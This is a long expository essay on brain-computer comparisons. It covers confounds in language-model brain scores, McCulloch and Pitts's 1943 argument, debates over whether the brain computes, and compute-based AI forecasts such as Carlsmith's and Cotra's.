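They also point out an inconsistency in how researchers treat evidence. If correlation with brain data implied that a model works as people do, a model that clearly does not work as people do should count against the premise. Such cases are easy to find. For example, changes to a photograph of a panda that are too small for a person to see can make a network classify it as a gibbon. Researchers usually respond to such failures by proposing to improve the network, while still treating its successes as evidence that it resembles the brain.

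A good fit can make a hypothesis more likely without proving it, as is true of most scientific evidence. How much more likely depends on whether other kinds of model would fit too. Suppose that a network which works like the brain has a 90% chance of reaching a certain score. If a network that works differently has only a 10% chance, reaching the score multiplies the odds in favour of the brain-like hypothesis by nine. If the other network has an 80% chance, the odds rise by only an eighth. Research on language models has examined how easily something quite unlike a brain could get the same score.

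### Language models and brain scores

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models, which learn to predict words in text, with brain recordings from people who were reading or listening to language. They used much the same regression method as in vision research to give each model what neuroscientists call a brain score. The best model, OpenAI's GPT2-XL, accounted for essentially all of the explainable variance in one of the three sets of recordings. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the human language system may also be optimised to predict the next word. Even untrained models with random weights scored surprisingly well, which suggested that their basic design might be brain-like.

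Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* They concentrated on a set in which people read passages of three or four sentences and a scanner measured their brain activity after each sentence. Earlier studies had divided the sentences at random between the data used to fit the regression and the data used to test it, so sentences from the same passage often ended up in both. Brain signals recorded close together in time tend to be similar, whatever the sentences mean, so a model could score well just by identifying which passage a sentence came from.

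To find out how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contained no information about language. It represented only which sentences belonged to the same passage and how close together they were. When the sentences were divided at random, this model beat GPT2-XL. It also accounted for about 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other.

The researchers then kept each passage entirely on one side of the data split. This almost reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers, and the middle layers went from the worst at predicting brain activity to the best. Any theory about the brain based on the original ranking would have rested on an effect of how the data was split.

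The success of untrained models had an equally simple explanation. Each sentence's length and position in the passage predicted brain activity better than the untrained model did, and adding the model did not improve the prediction. The model encoded length and position by accident. It had a separate random code for each position in the text, which made sentences in the same position look alike. One of its mathematical functions also gave every word a slightly positive average activity, so longer sentences had higher totals when the researchers added up the activity for all the words.

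For the trained model, sentence length, sentence position and fixed representations of individual words accounted for most of the score. The small remainder depended on the sense each word took in context and on sentence structure. This remainder is the most interesting part for a theory of language, since a list of words would not provide it, but it is far smaller than the original scores suggested.

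Later work has found that brain scores are widespread but has not made them much more informative. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that language models predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. The study tested two possible explanations of why some layers predict better than others: surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is, and how far each layer compresses its information. Neither followed the pattern of brain scores across the layers. This counts against the idea that the scores arise because brains and models predict words or compress information in the same way. The models and the brain may mainly share stable information about what words mean.

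*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) set a stricter standard. A model had to predict brain activity better than several controls, such as random features and the model's own features shifted in time. It also had to reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains, lose accuracy in the right places when Jia removed a particular kind of information from it, and come reasonably close to the agreement between repeated brain measurements. None of the 146 combined comparisons met any of these four requirements.

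Jia worked from data that had already been processed, and only 35 of 414 basic comparisons showed even a positive correlation between the model's predictions and the recordings. Features that predict so little were unlikely to pass harder tests, so the failure may come partly from the data or the processing. To check that the method could detect real similarity, Jia used one brain recording in place of the model. The method detected similarity between repeated recordings in one dataset, but not between different people in another. The study is better evidence that brain scores need strict controls than that language models have nothing in common with brains.

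### New stimuli and interventions

Using a model to design the next experiment can make its predictions less likely to succeed by accident. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo used a convolutional network to generate images that should strongly activate chosen sites in area V4 of monkeys. The images, many of which looked like abstract textures, activated most of the sites more strongly than any natural image the researchers had tried. A model that depended on accidental regularities in ordinary photographs would probably have failed, because the generated images lacked them.

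Greta Tuckute, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues did something similar with language in 2024. They fitted a model based on GPT2-XL to brain responses to 1,000 sentences, then used it to search for new sentences that should produce unusually strong or weak responses. The sentences had the predicted effects in people whose data they had not used to fit the model. This is much better evidence than a high score on randomly divided sentences, because both the passages and the people were different. The result shows that the model can predict which sentences activate the language areas, but it does not show how those areas process them. Similarly, in Guest and Martin's example, someone who knew the clockwork clock well could predict what the digital one would show at any hour without knowing how it worked.

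Generated stimuli can also reveal differences between networks and people that ordinary stimuli do not. Jenelle Feather, Josh McDermott and colleagues (2023) started with a natural image or sound and generated another that produced almost the same activity in a chosen layer of a network. If the network ignored the same differences as people do, people should have recognised both versions as the same thing. But they could not recognise versions generated from the later layers of many networks, including some that had predicted brain responses well.

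To find out how a brain produces a response, an experimenter usually has to change one of its parts. TD learning assigns a particular job to dopamine neurons, so Steinberg's group could add an artificial error signal and check whether the rats learned what the theory predicted. A brain score does not assign jobs to neurons, because the regression may combine thousands of network units to predict the response at a single site. Removing information from the network, as Jia did, tests what the prediction depends on but does not change the brain. Before experimenters can compare the effects of silencing neurons in the visual cortex with those of damaging a network, they must decide which units correspond to those neurons, and a good fit does not show which ones do.

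## Whether the brain is a computer

In the last section of their 1943 paper, headed "Consequences", McCulloch and Pitts argued that the activity of neurons is propositional, that mental events consist of this activity, and that neurophysiology could therefore account for the whole of psychology. This claim is much broader than those about temporal-difference learning and brain scores, which concern particular algorithms and parts of the brain. Hardly anyone now accepts their original argument, but many scientists and philosophers still hold, for other reasons, that the brain computes.

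### The argument of 1943

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A neuron either fires or does not.
2. A proposition can therefore describe its firing, by stating that the events needed to trigger it have just occurred.
3. The firings in a net depend on one another as compound propositions depend on their parts.
4. The smallest mental event, McCulloch's "psychon", "can be no less than the activity of a single neuron".
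5. That activity is "inherently propositional", so every mental event is about something.
6. The basic relations in psychology are therefore those of two-valued logic, and a complete description of the net would give psychologists everything they could hope to achieve.

McCulloch and Pitts also inferred from their nets that our knowledge of the world is "incomplete as to space and indefinite as to time", and cited eyewitnesses who contradict one another. A net's present state and input determine its next state, but they don't determine its previous one. If an OR neuron fires, either input could have caused it. If a neuron that excites itself is firing, its input must have fired at some time, but nothing in the net records when.

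McCulloch and Pitts told psychiatrists that "for prognosis, history is never necessary", which Piccinini reads as a rejection of psychoanalysis. The claim is true of a net if someone knows its wiring and complete present state, because the past can affect the future only through the present. But no psychiatrist knows the state of billions of neurons, and a patient's history is some of the best evidence about it.

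### Why logical relations do not supply a meaning

The first three steps are about describing neurons, but the fifth treats a neuron's firing as itself a proposition. A proposition can describe the firing because the neuron has two states. A door also has two states, and nobody thinks that an open door asserts anything. Piccinini finds the same inference, from the form of neural events to their mental character, in McCulloch's letters and talks of the time, and expects most readers to think it fallacious.

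The logical relations between neurons cannot supply the missing meaning, because they stay the same whatever the firings stand for. If neuron C fires only when A and B have both just fired, that relation holds whether A and B respond to cold and wet or to a bell and food. Even whether C computes AND or OR depends on whether firing or silence counts as "true", a convention that Shannon could choose for his switches but that nobody chose for the brain.

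McCulloch held that an impulse means that its cause has occurred. This makes mistakes hard to explain. In the heat illusion, the heat neuron fires after an impulse from the heat receptor or a brief impulse from the cold receptor. By McCulloch's account, its firing means that one or the other has happened, which is true. But when the cold receptor caused the firing, the person is wrong to feel that something hot has touched the skin. Philosophers later called this the disjunction problem. If a signal has several possible causes and means that one of them has occurred, it seemingly can never be false.

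A neuron that fired without its usual causes would send a false message. McCulloch deliberately left out such malfunctions because, as he explained in a 1943 letter, they "lead rather to a theory of error than a theory of knowledge". But a theory of knowledge has to distinguish knowledge from error. Piccinini adds that McCulloch never stated the problem of how mental states get their content, and that writers on computational theories of mind began to discuss it explicitly only in the late 1960s.

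The logician Frederic Fitch, who reviewed McCulloch and Pitts's paper in 1944, pointed out that it did not quite contain what logicians call a logical calculus. A calculus needs rules for deriving one statement from another, and McCulloch and Pitts gave only a way to write statements down. Their formulas describe what makes each neuron fire but do not show that the net reasons.

The last step would fail even if every impulse had a meaning. A mental event may depend on many neurons, and a group of two-valued neurons can have more than two values. A hundred neurons that each fire or stay silent can register 101 levels of brightness by how many fire. One level can be slightly higher than another, whereas true and false do not differ by degree.

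### An idealisation cited as evidence

Piccinini also criticizes how people later used the theory. McCulloch wanted to explain knowledge through logic, so he and Pitts simplified neurons until logic could describe them. Piccinini finds it ironic that others then cited the theory as evidence that the brain is a computing mechanism.

McCulloch and Pitts assumed that all neurons fire in step because they needed this to apply logic to the nets. The nets' logical behaviour is therefore flawed evidence about brains, since it depends on that assumption. The theorems that replace one kind of neuron with another don't solve this problem, because the neurons are assumed to fire in step in both the original net and its replacement.

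The theory also changed what people meant by computing. Before 1943, as Piccinini puts it, computing was a human activity like cooking or walking. In McCulloch and Pitts's theory every net computes, so if brains are nets of this kind, all neural activity is computation. Many theorists later went back to differential equations, but they still described neurons as computing.

Physiologists had established the all-or-none law by experiment, so Piccinini's criticism does not apply to it. But the law shows only that impulses have two values, not that the brain uses them as a digital computer uses its digits.

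### The Church-Turing thesis

People have also used the Church-Turing thesis, from mathematical logic, to try to support the claim that the brain is a computer. The thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute any function for which there is an effective method, meaning a finite recipe that a person can follow mechanically, such as long division. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed definitions of what such methods can calculate, and the two definitions were equivalent. Nobody can strictly prove the thesis, because "effective method" is an informal idea, but every serious attempt to make the idea precise has led to the same functions.

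McCulloch and Pitts thought that their nets gave the Church-Turing thesis a "psychological justification", since an organism could compute the same numbers as a Turing machine. (They mistakenly included primitive recursiveness among the equivalent definitions of computability. Turing machines can compute some functions that are not primitive recursive.) This justification assumes that brains have the same limits as the nets, but the nets have those limits because of how McCulloch and Pitts defined them.

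Later writers turned the argument round and used the thesis to support the theory of the brain. A typical version is:

- A Turing machine can compute anything computable.
- Whatever a brain does is computable.
- Therefore the brain is a computer.

The thesis does not establish the second premise, because it concerns what a person can calculate by following a recipe, not what physical processes can occur in a brain. Even if the premise were true, the conclusion would not follow. Brette (2022), in *Brains as Computers*, gives the example of the solar system. Astronomers can compute the paths of the planets, but the planets do not move by carrying out an algorithm. Similarly, a program can simulate Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the axon by calculating the voltage in a series of small steps, but a real membrane does not take those steps.

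### Two meanings of "computer"

Brette was replying to the neuroscientists Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who had argued that the dispute is mostly about words. They thought computer scientists use "computer" for any physical machinery that could in principle compute every computable function, while other people usually mean a manufactured device that runs a stored program one step at a time. They argued that the brain is literally a computer by the first definition and clearly not one by the second.

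The psychologist Gary Marcus made a related point in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* (The New York Times, 2015). Critics often think only of computers like laptops, and object that people don't download apps to their brains. This is a good objection to comparing a brain with a laptop, but it does not rule out other kinds of computer.

Richards and Lillicrap's best argument is that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, given enough time. This is true, and it is how Turing originally thought of computation. But it shows only that people can compute when they follow instructions, not that they compute when they see or walk. Brette accepts that an educated person can be a computer in this sense, but not that a cat or a young child can.

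They also pointed out that artificial neural networks can compute any computable function, and that real neural circuits are probably at least as capable. Brette replies that someone could wire up enough electronic components to compute any such function, yet a pile of components is not a computer. McCulloch and Pitts's method for building nets has the same limitation, because it shows what a designer could make from formal neurons, and a brain has no designer to rearrange its neurons for each new task.

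### A slide rule and a moth

*How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (Maley, 2022) starts from the people and machines that did calculations before electronic computers. Many of the people used slide rules, which represent numbers by lengths. Any definition of computation should include these analogue devices as well as digital ones.

The mathematical theory of computation cannot be used to determine which physical objects compute. Maley compares this to asking whether the number of clouds in a photograph is prime. Someone who has counted the clouds can use number theory to answer, but number theory does not define where one cloud ends and the next begins. Maley therefore proposes a physical test, under which a device computes if it has a mechanism that manipulates representations, and if that mechanism responds to and changes only the properties that do the representing.

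A digital computer might represent the number 86, which is 01010110 in binary, by eight voltages, with 5 volts for each 1 and 0 volts for each 0. An analogue computer might represent it by a single voltage of 86 volts. Changing these voltages in the right way is part of a computation, but painting the circuit red is not. A light switch does not compute, because its positions do not represent anything.

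Maley's biological example is a moth that hears a hunting bat. Nerve cells in its ear fire faster as the sound gets louder. At low rates the moth steers away from the sound, and at high rates it flies erratically or closes its wings. Maley concludes that the firing rate represents how close the bat is, and that the moth's nervous system computes with that rate. The computation is analogue because one quantity stands for another.

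This is a much better argument than the one from 1943. It does not rely on the all-or-none law, and it could turn out to be false of a particular brain or part of a brain. It also allows for the many things neurons do that are not computation, such as keeping themselves alive. But it depends almost entirely on the word "representation", and so it runs into the disjunction problem again. Maley says the firing rate represents the bat's closeness or the intensity of the sound, but a loud bat far away could produce the same rate as a quiet one nearby. The moth has made a mistake about one of them if the rate represents closeness, but not if it represents loudness.

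Piccinini's own definition avoids this difficulty. In *The Computational Theory of Cognition*, he says that a physical system computes when it manipulates variables that different physical materials could carry, and doing so is its function. He argues that the brain has mechanisms of this kind, and leaves open whether the variables represent anything. He still needs a way to say what a mechanism's function is, which is hard because, as McCulloch complained to von Neumann, brains come without a blueprint.

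### Programs without a programmer

Brette thinks the comparison is misleading because a computer, in both ordinary and technical usage, is a machine that someone can program. The programmer changes the software, and the hardware runs it. Wilder Penfield, the neurosurgeon who mapped the areas of the cortex that control and sense the body, believed that the brain is literally a computer and that a separate mind programs it. Most neuroscientists reject the idea of a separate mind, so they need another account of what the program is and who changes it.

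If the brain runs a program, the obvious candidate is the strengths of its synapses. In an artificial network, a programmer or training procedure sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the network runs. Brette points out that synapses change while the brain is working, through the brain's own processes. The modeller draws the line between a program and the activity it controls.

In an excerpt from his 2026 book *The Brain, In Theory*, Brette rejects the reply that evolution is the programmer, because the genome does not specify the strength of each synapse and natural selection works on random changes rather than on instructions written with a goal in mind. He also argues that learning is not self-programming, since a cat cannot rewire itself to play chess. According to the publisher's summary, Brette argues more broadly that living organisms are not engineered, so the brain is not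 a "biological computer".

Brette also objects to the idea of a neural code, because a code needs a reader and the brain does not divide neatly into a part that encodes the world and a part that decodes it. The word "memory" also doesn't explain much when neuroscientists borrow it from computers, since engineers had borrowed it from people. Brette calls this a double metaphor. Canguilhem had made a similar complaint about using machines to explain organs.

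The argument about programs is strong against the claim that the brain is a programmable computer, but weaker against the claim that it computes. Maley replies that analogue computation does not require software, and a slide rule has none. Brette himself notes in the 2026 excerpt that philosophers generally ask whether the brain computes, not whether it is a computer. The argument about the double metaphor is not decisive either, because a borrowed word can become part of a good theory, as "current" did in physics.

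Brette and Maley differ more clearly over simple control devices. A steam engine's governor has spinning weights that rise as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. Brette uses it as an example of feedback without an algorithm. But the height of the weights varies with the engine's speed and controls the valve. If the height represents the speed, the governor passes Maley's test and is a small analogue computer. In that case "the brain computes" may well be true, but we learn little from it about how a brain differs from a governor.

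The fly's T4 cells multiply signals by closing chloride channels. Maley could call this an analogue computation and Brette could call it a physical law relating light to voltage, yet they could agree about every measurement from the cell. Experiments tested whether the cells multiply this way by reducing the channel, which changed how the flies steered. The results would have been just as informative if nobody had used the word "computation".

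### Computation as a simplification

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) that the brain is too varied and changeable for any model to describe it literally. Burnston (2024), in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, explains how Chirimuuta applies this argument to computation. Comparing the brain to a computer lets neuroscientists treat some neural activity as information processing and the rest as background, which makes the brain simple enough to study mathematically. But Chirimuuta denies that the success of such a model shows that the brain itself computes.

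Chirimuuta's view explains why a computational model can be useful despite leaving a lot out. A list of the brain's computations would leave out its energy use, for example. In a later article on the energy costs of AI, she gives an estimate that the brain accounts for 20% of the body's resting metabolism.

Burnston objects that Chirimuuta treats computation as a series of separate algorithmic stages and ignores analogue computation, although neuroscientists now often describe the changing activity of whole populations of neurons as computation. Burnston also objects that she states without qualification that the real brain could not be a computer. If every description of the brain is a simplification made for some purpose, that claim should be one too.

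Haueis's *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted* summarises further replies to the book. Zoe Drayson argues that complicated and irregular models can still give knowledge of a world that does not depend on us. Danielle Williams argues that part of cognition is computation, even if the brain does not literally implement the descriptions in computational models. Ida Momennejad is closer to Chirimuuta, and warns that researchers may mistake optimisation-based models of intelligence for biological facts.

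Michael Kirchhoff goes further than Chirimuuta. An introduction to Kirchhoff's *The Idealized Mind* (2025) compares computation in the brain to an ideal gas, which does not exist. In this view, neurons do not literally send messages or process information, and such ideas are at most useful for building models.

The comparison with gases does not quite support this conclusion. No gas is ideal, but real gases have pressure and temperature, and at low pressures they follow the ideal gas law closely. An idealised model can still describe something real approximately. The digital description of a laptop is also idealised, because the voltages in its circuits vary continuously, yet a laptop computes. Kirchhoff would need a reason to treat brains differently. Perhaps the best one is that engineers designed the laptop's circuits so that small variations in voltage would not matter, whereas such variations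 often affect what a neuron does.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

In 1946 von Neumann likened studying the brain with existing methods to dropping cobblestones into the ENIAC. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied common methods of analysing brain data to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip in the Apple I and other early home computers. Engineers know how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check the results against what was already known.

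The simulation included all the chip's connections and 3,510 of its transistors, which act as switches. Jonas and Kording used three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours". They removed one transistor at a time, as if damaging a tiny part of a brain, and checked whether each game would still start.

| Effect of removing the transistor | Number of transistors |
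|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| One or two of the games fail to start | 385 |

Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but they carry out simple operations that any program can use. The games are programs stored outside the chip. A researcher who knew nothing about the chip might mistakenly call one of these transistors a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

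Von Neumann's adder shows how this mistake can arise. If someone removes the element with a threshold of 3, which supplies the sum digit when both digits and the carry are 1, the adder still gives the right answers for 1 + 1 and 5 + 2, because neither sum requires that element. But it gives 8 for 7 + 3. If only one game needed a sum like 7 + 3 to start, the element would seem specialised for that game.

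Jonas and Kording's other methods also produced results that looked meaningful. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen, although their functions weren't directly related to brightness. When the researchers averaged the activity in each region of the chip, they found rhythms like those in brain recordings. A method for finding patterns shared by many transistors picked out the chip's clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory. But none of the methods revealed how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

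Neuroscientists should be careful about assigning a function to a part of the brain because damage to it disrupts one task, or because its activity follows one feature of a stimulus. Complete data do not solve this problem, which Jonas and Kording still faced with a perfect wiring diagram of a microprocessor and the ability to record every transistor. Similar difficulties arise in small nervous systems. *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* recounts that a circuit of about 30 neurons in a lobster's stomach can produce very different behaviours, and that very different circuits can produce the same one.

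The experiment does not show that these methods fail on brains. A processor uses the same few circuits for almost everything, while many areas of the brain are specialised. Damage to the primary visual cortex, for example, causes blindness in part of the field of view. Three games are also a very small sample of what the chip can do. A neuroscientist could use many more tasks, and could start from a hypothesis about the mechanism, as researchers did with the fly's T4 cells.

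Jonas and Kording's experiment does not bear on whether the brain is a computer. They chose a microprocessor because people already understand it, and they could have made much the same point with any complicated machine whose workings they knew. This use of a machine is unusual in neuroscience because it tests the field's methods without assuming that the machine resembles a brain.

### Does each age pick its newest machine?

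The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in *From Tools to Theories* (1991) that scientists compare minds with machines because they often turn the tools they use every day into theories of what they study. After psychologists adopted statistical tests in the 1940s and 1950s, some of them began to describe the mind as a statistician. In 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets proposed that deciding whether a faint light has appeared is much like testing a statistical hypothesis. In 1967 Harold Kelley suggested that people explain one another's behaviour using something like the analysis of variance, a standard statistical method.

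Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein later argued that computers followed the same path. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described thinking as computation in the 1950s, but most psychologists accepted the idea only after computers became ordinary equipment in their laboratories.

McCulloch's own tool was logical notation. In a 1943 letter that Piccinini quotes, he recalled that he first used the symbols of Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* only to keep track of activity in nets of neurons. The calculus was "at work for seven years" before he saw what it implied about knowledge. In his 1960 lecture he put the idea of propositional mental events first, so his accounts don't entirely agree. But the letter is a good example of what Gigerenzer describes, because it shows how a method of keeping records became a theory of the mind.

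In 1990 the computer scientist John Daugman reviewed the history of comparing the brain to technology, from waterworks to clockwork to computers. He warned that a new metaphor can seem liberating at first and later confine people's thinking. The historical record only partly supports the stronger claim, made by other writers, that each age compares the brain with its newest machine.

| Comparison | Was the technology new? | What became of the comparison |
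|---|---|---|
| Fountains, 1630s | No, and the idea of a fluid or spirit in the nerves was thousands of years old | Experiments on nerves and muscles refuted it |
| Telegraph, from about 1850 | Yes | Nerve signals proved far slower, but the equation for undersea cables became part of physiology |
| Telephone exchange, 1890s | Fairly new | A neuroscientist was still comparing consciousness to a switchboard in 2014 |
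| Iron wire in acid, from about 1918 | No | It led to a correct prediction about impulses in nerve fibres with myelin |
| Hologram, 1969 | Yes | Few researchers adopted it |
| Computer, from the 1940s | McCulloch and Pitts published before the first programmable electronic computer was working | It is still the usual comparison |

New technology clearly influences which comparisons people draw with the brain and which become popular. But scientists have also used old devices and ignored new ones. Comparisons with the internet remain relatively rare, according to *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain*, although the internet is newer than the computer. The 1943 theory also doesn't fit the usual story, in which people invent a machine and then compare the brain to it. McCulloch and Pitts's formal neurons came first, and von Neumann then used them to describe a computer.

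The failure of older comparisons is weak evidence that the comparison with computers will fail too, although some critics draw that conclusion. Lists of discarded metaphors usually leave out the cable and the iron wire, which succeeded. The comparisons that failed also did so for specific reasons, such as the slowness of nerve signals, that do not count against the idea that the brain computes. Critics and defenders of that idea both need evidence about what neurons do.

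## What resemblance to a brain shows about a machine

People also argue from brains to machines. A brain is a physical thing that thinks, so perhaps a machine with as much processing power could think too. Von Neumann compared the ENIAC with the brain by the number, speed and size of their parts. Later writers looked for a single figure for the computing power a machine would need to do what a brain does.

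### Counting a brain's operations

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, worked out such a figure for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The unit is the floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The main calculation has three steps:

1. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. An average synapse receives 0.1 to 1 impulses per second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ impulses reach synapses every second.
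3. Modelling the effect of each impulse takes 1 to 100 operations, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Many earlier estimates assumed 10 or even 100 impulses per second. Carlsmith chose a lower rate because impulses use energy. By one calculation, an average of 1.8 per second in every neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The low figure in the third step treats an impulse as a single addition to the receiving cell's voltage. The high figure includes the opening and closing of channels over time, which one researcher put at 40 operations, and a margin for the unknown.

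The range also assumes that working out when each neuron fires does not require much more computation than this. Whether that is true depends on what one takes a neuron to be. The table assumes 10¹¹ neurons.

| Model of the neuron | Operations per neuron per second | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| McCulloch-Pitts threshold, checked every half millisecond | 2,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Voltage that adds up, leaks and fires at a threshold | 5,000 to 13,000 | 5 × 10¹⁴ to 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
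| Hodgkin and Huxley's equations | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer artificial network | 20 billion | 2 × 10²¹ |

Unlike the first three rows, the last row includes the synapses. Replacing the gate with a deep network multiplies the total by about ten million.

The last row comes from the network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a simulated cortical neuron. Carlsmith gave it limited weight, partly because a smaller network might do the same job. Modelling dendrites need not take much more computation, either. Adding up 1,000 inputs and applying a threshold-like curve takes about 1,010 operations, if the curve takes 10. Splitting the inputs evenly among ten branches, each with its own curve, raises the total to only 1,120. The increase is larger if the model must recalculate every branch each millisecond, even when few impulses arrive. A neuron also doesn't have all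 the abilities of the network that predicts it, just as a hurricane can't do everything that the supercomputer predicting it can.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough for a machine to do what a person does, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%. A machine that worked differently from a brain might need fewer operations to do the same tasks, so his estimate is not a minimum. In 2020 a supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars could perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, but nobody knew how to program it to match a person.

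### Forecasts based on brains

Forecasters had been using such figures for decades. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to do the retina's job, scaled it up to the whole brain and got 10¹⁴ calculations per second. He expected machines to match people by about 2010, and later moved the date to 2040.

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, made the most influential forecast of this kind in 2020. She was predicting "transformative AI", which she defined in a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

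Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra treated the brain as a "proof of concept", reasoning that whatever amount of computation trained the human brain must be enough to train a general intelligence. But it is unclear what counts as the brain's training. If it is one person's life up to about the age of 30, it lasts roughly a billion seconds, which at 10¹⁵ operations per second comes to 10²⁴ operations. If it is all of evolution since the first neurons, the total is vastly larger. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each with the processing power of a nematode worm. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, this gave a median of about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave more weight to estimates of the operations needed to train an artificial network that does about as much computation as a brain.

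Google's language model PaLM, from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. This is more than the estimate for a human brain over a lifetime, yet PaLM could not do most of what an adult can. Either the brain's true figure is higher, or people learn more from each operation than PaLM did.

*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists Cotra's median dates as 2050 for her best guess, 2040 for aggressive assumptions and 2090 for conservative ones. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra raised her estimate of the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 18% to 35%.

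Cotra's forecast went wrong more because of its assumed growth in computing power than because of its comparison with the brain. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares her assumptions with later data on "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Cotra had expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her figure for algorithms came mostly from a single study of image recognition, and she had said she researched that part least. When John Crox put the newer data into a related model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

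Growth this fast also makes the disagreement about neurons matter less to forecasts. Using the seven-layer network instead of Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ multiplies the requirement by two million, which adds about 11 years to a forecast at 3.6-fold annual growth and about six at 10.7-fold.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating how much computing power general intelligence needs was always the hard part, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. The two criticisms overlap, because a better algorithm reduces the computing power a task requires. It is too early to judge the original forecast. Economic growth had not sped up tenfold by late 2026, though AI had advanced much faster than Cotra's model assumed.

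Some forecasters have since stopped basing their predictions about AI on comparisons with the brain. The AI Futures Project predicts when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. By the middle of 2026 the project was basing its forecasts on how much AI speeds up programmers, how much AI companies earn, and how long a task AI can complete. These three measurements, none of which requires a view about what a neuron does, gave similar dates.

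### "It has neurons" and "it is not like a brain"

In July 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected Rosenblatt's perceptron to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The perceptron had artificial neurons, but because it had only one trainable layer, it could not learn exclusive OR directly from the two inputs.

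A language model before training is an even clearer counterexample. It has the same units and connections as the finished model, but its weights are random and it produces gibberish. The finished model's abilities come from its trained weights. The brain proves that some physical system can think, which is a good reason to believe that a machine might. But the fact that a particular machine's parts share a name with the brain's is no reason to believe that the machine thinks.

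Differences from a brain do not by themselves show that a machine cannot reason. Language models send no impulses, have no bodies, and learn by backpropagation, which nobody has found in a brain. These facts rule out reasoning only if the brain's way of reasoning is the only way. Very different mechanisms can perform the same task, as a slide rule and a pocket calculator do when they multiply.

Judgements about what AI can't do have also become outdated quickly. Baria and Cross (2021), in *The brain is a computer is a brain*, wrote that AI could not out-think or outperform people "except in a few respects". Carlsmith's 2020 examples of what a brain can do included reading a description of a complex software problem and writing working code for it within an hour, which AI systems now do routinely. The research organisation METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and in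 February 2026 Alexander wrote that AI systems were about to manage day-long tasks. By mid-2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts in preliminary tests of research judgement, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

A machine's success at one kind of task is not a safe guide to its success at another, though with people it often is. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on some easily checked software engineering tasks that would take a person years or decades. For 90% reliability, the forecast drops to tasks that would take hours or days. A programmer who could finish a ten-year project would hardly ever fail at a week's work, so anyone who judged the machine by human standards would get one of these figures wrong.

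Performance is also difficult to measure. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times faster, while Anthropic's staff estimated in an internal survey in April 2026 that it made them about 4 times faster. METR thought its figure was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, and Anthropic's employees may well have overestimated. Better experiments could narrow this gap, but comparing AI more closely with the brain could not.

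### Consciousness

Carlsmith set consciousness aside and counted a machine as matching a brain if it turned the same inputs into equally good outputs. The method therefore includes only processes that affect the signals between cells. This simplification is sensible for task performance, but philosophers disagree about whether it would also preserve conscious experience.

David Chalmers has argued that a machine organised in the same way as a conscious brain would also be conscious. He imagines surgeons replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour stays the same throughout, including everything they say about their experiences. If those experiences were fading, the person would be more and more mistaken about them while otherwise thinking clearly. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that consciousness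 depends on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of.

John Searle argued in 1980 that a simulation need not have the effects of the thing it simulates. A simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and simulated neurons might likewise fail to produce experience. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has more recently suggested that consciousness may depend on being alive, particularly on how organisms regulate and maintain themselves. On this view, the chemistry that Carlsmith could ignore may be essential. Seth also questions the story of the chips, because a part that did everything a neuron does might have to be a living cell.

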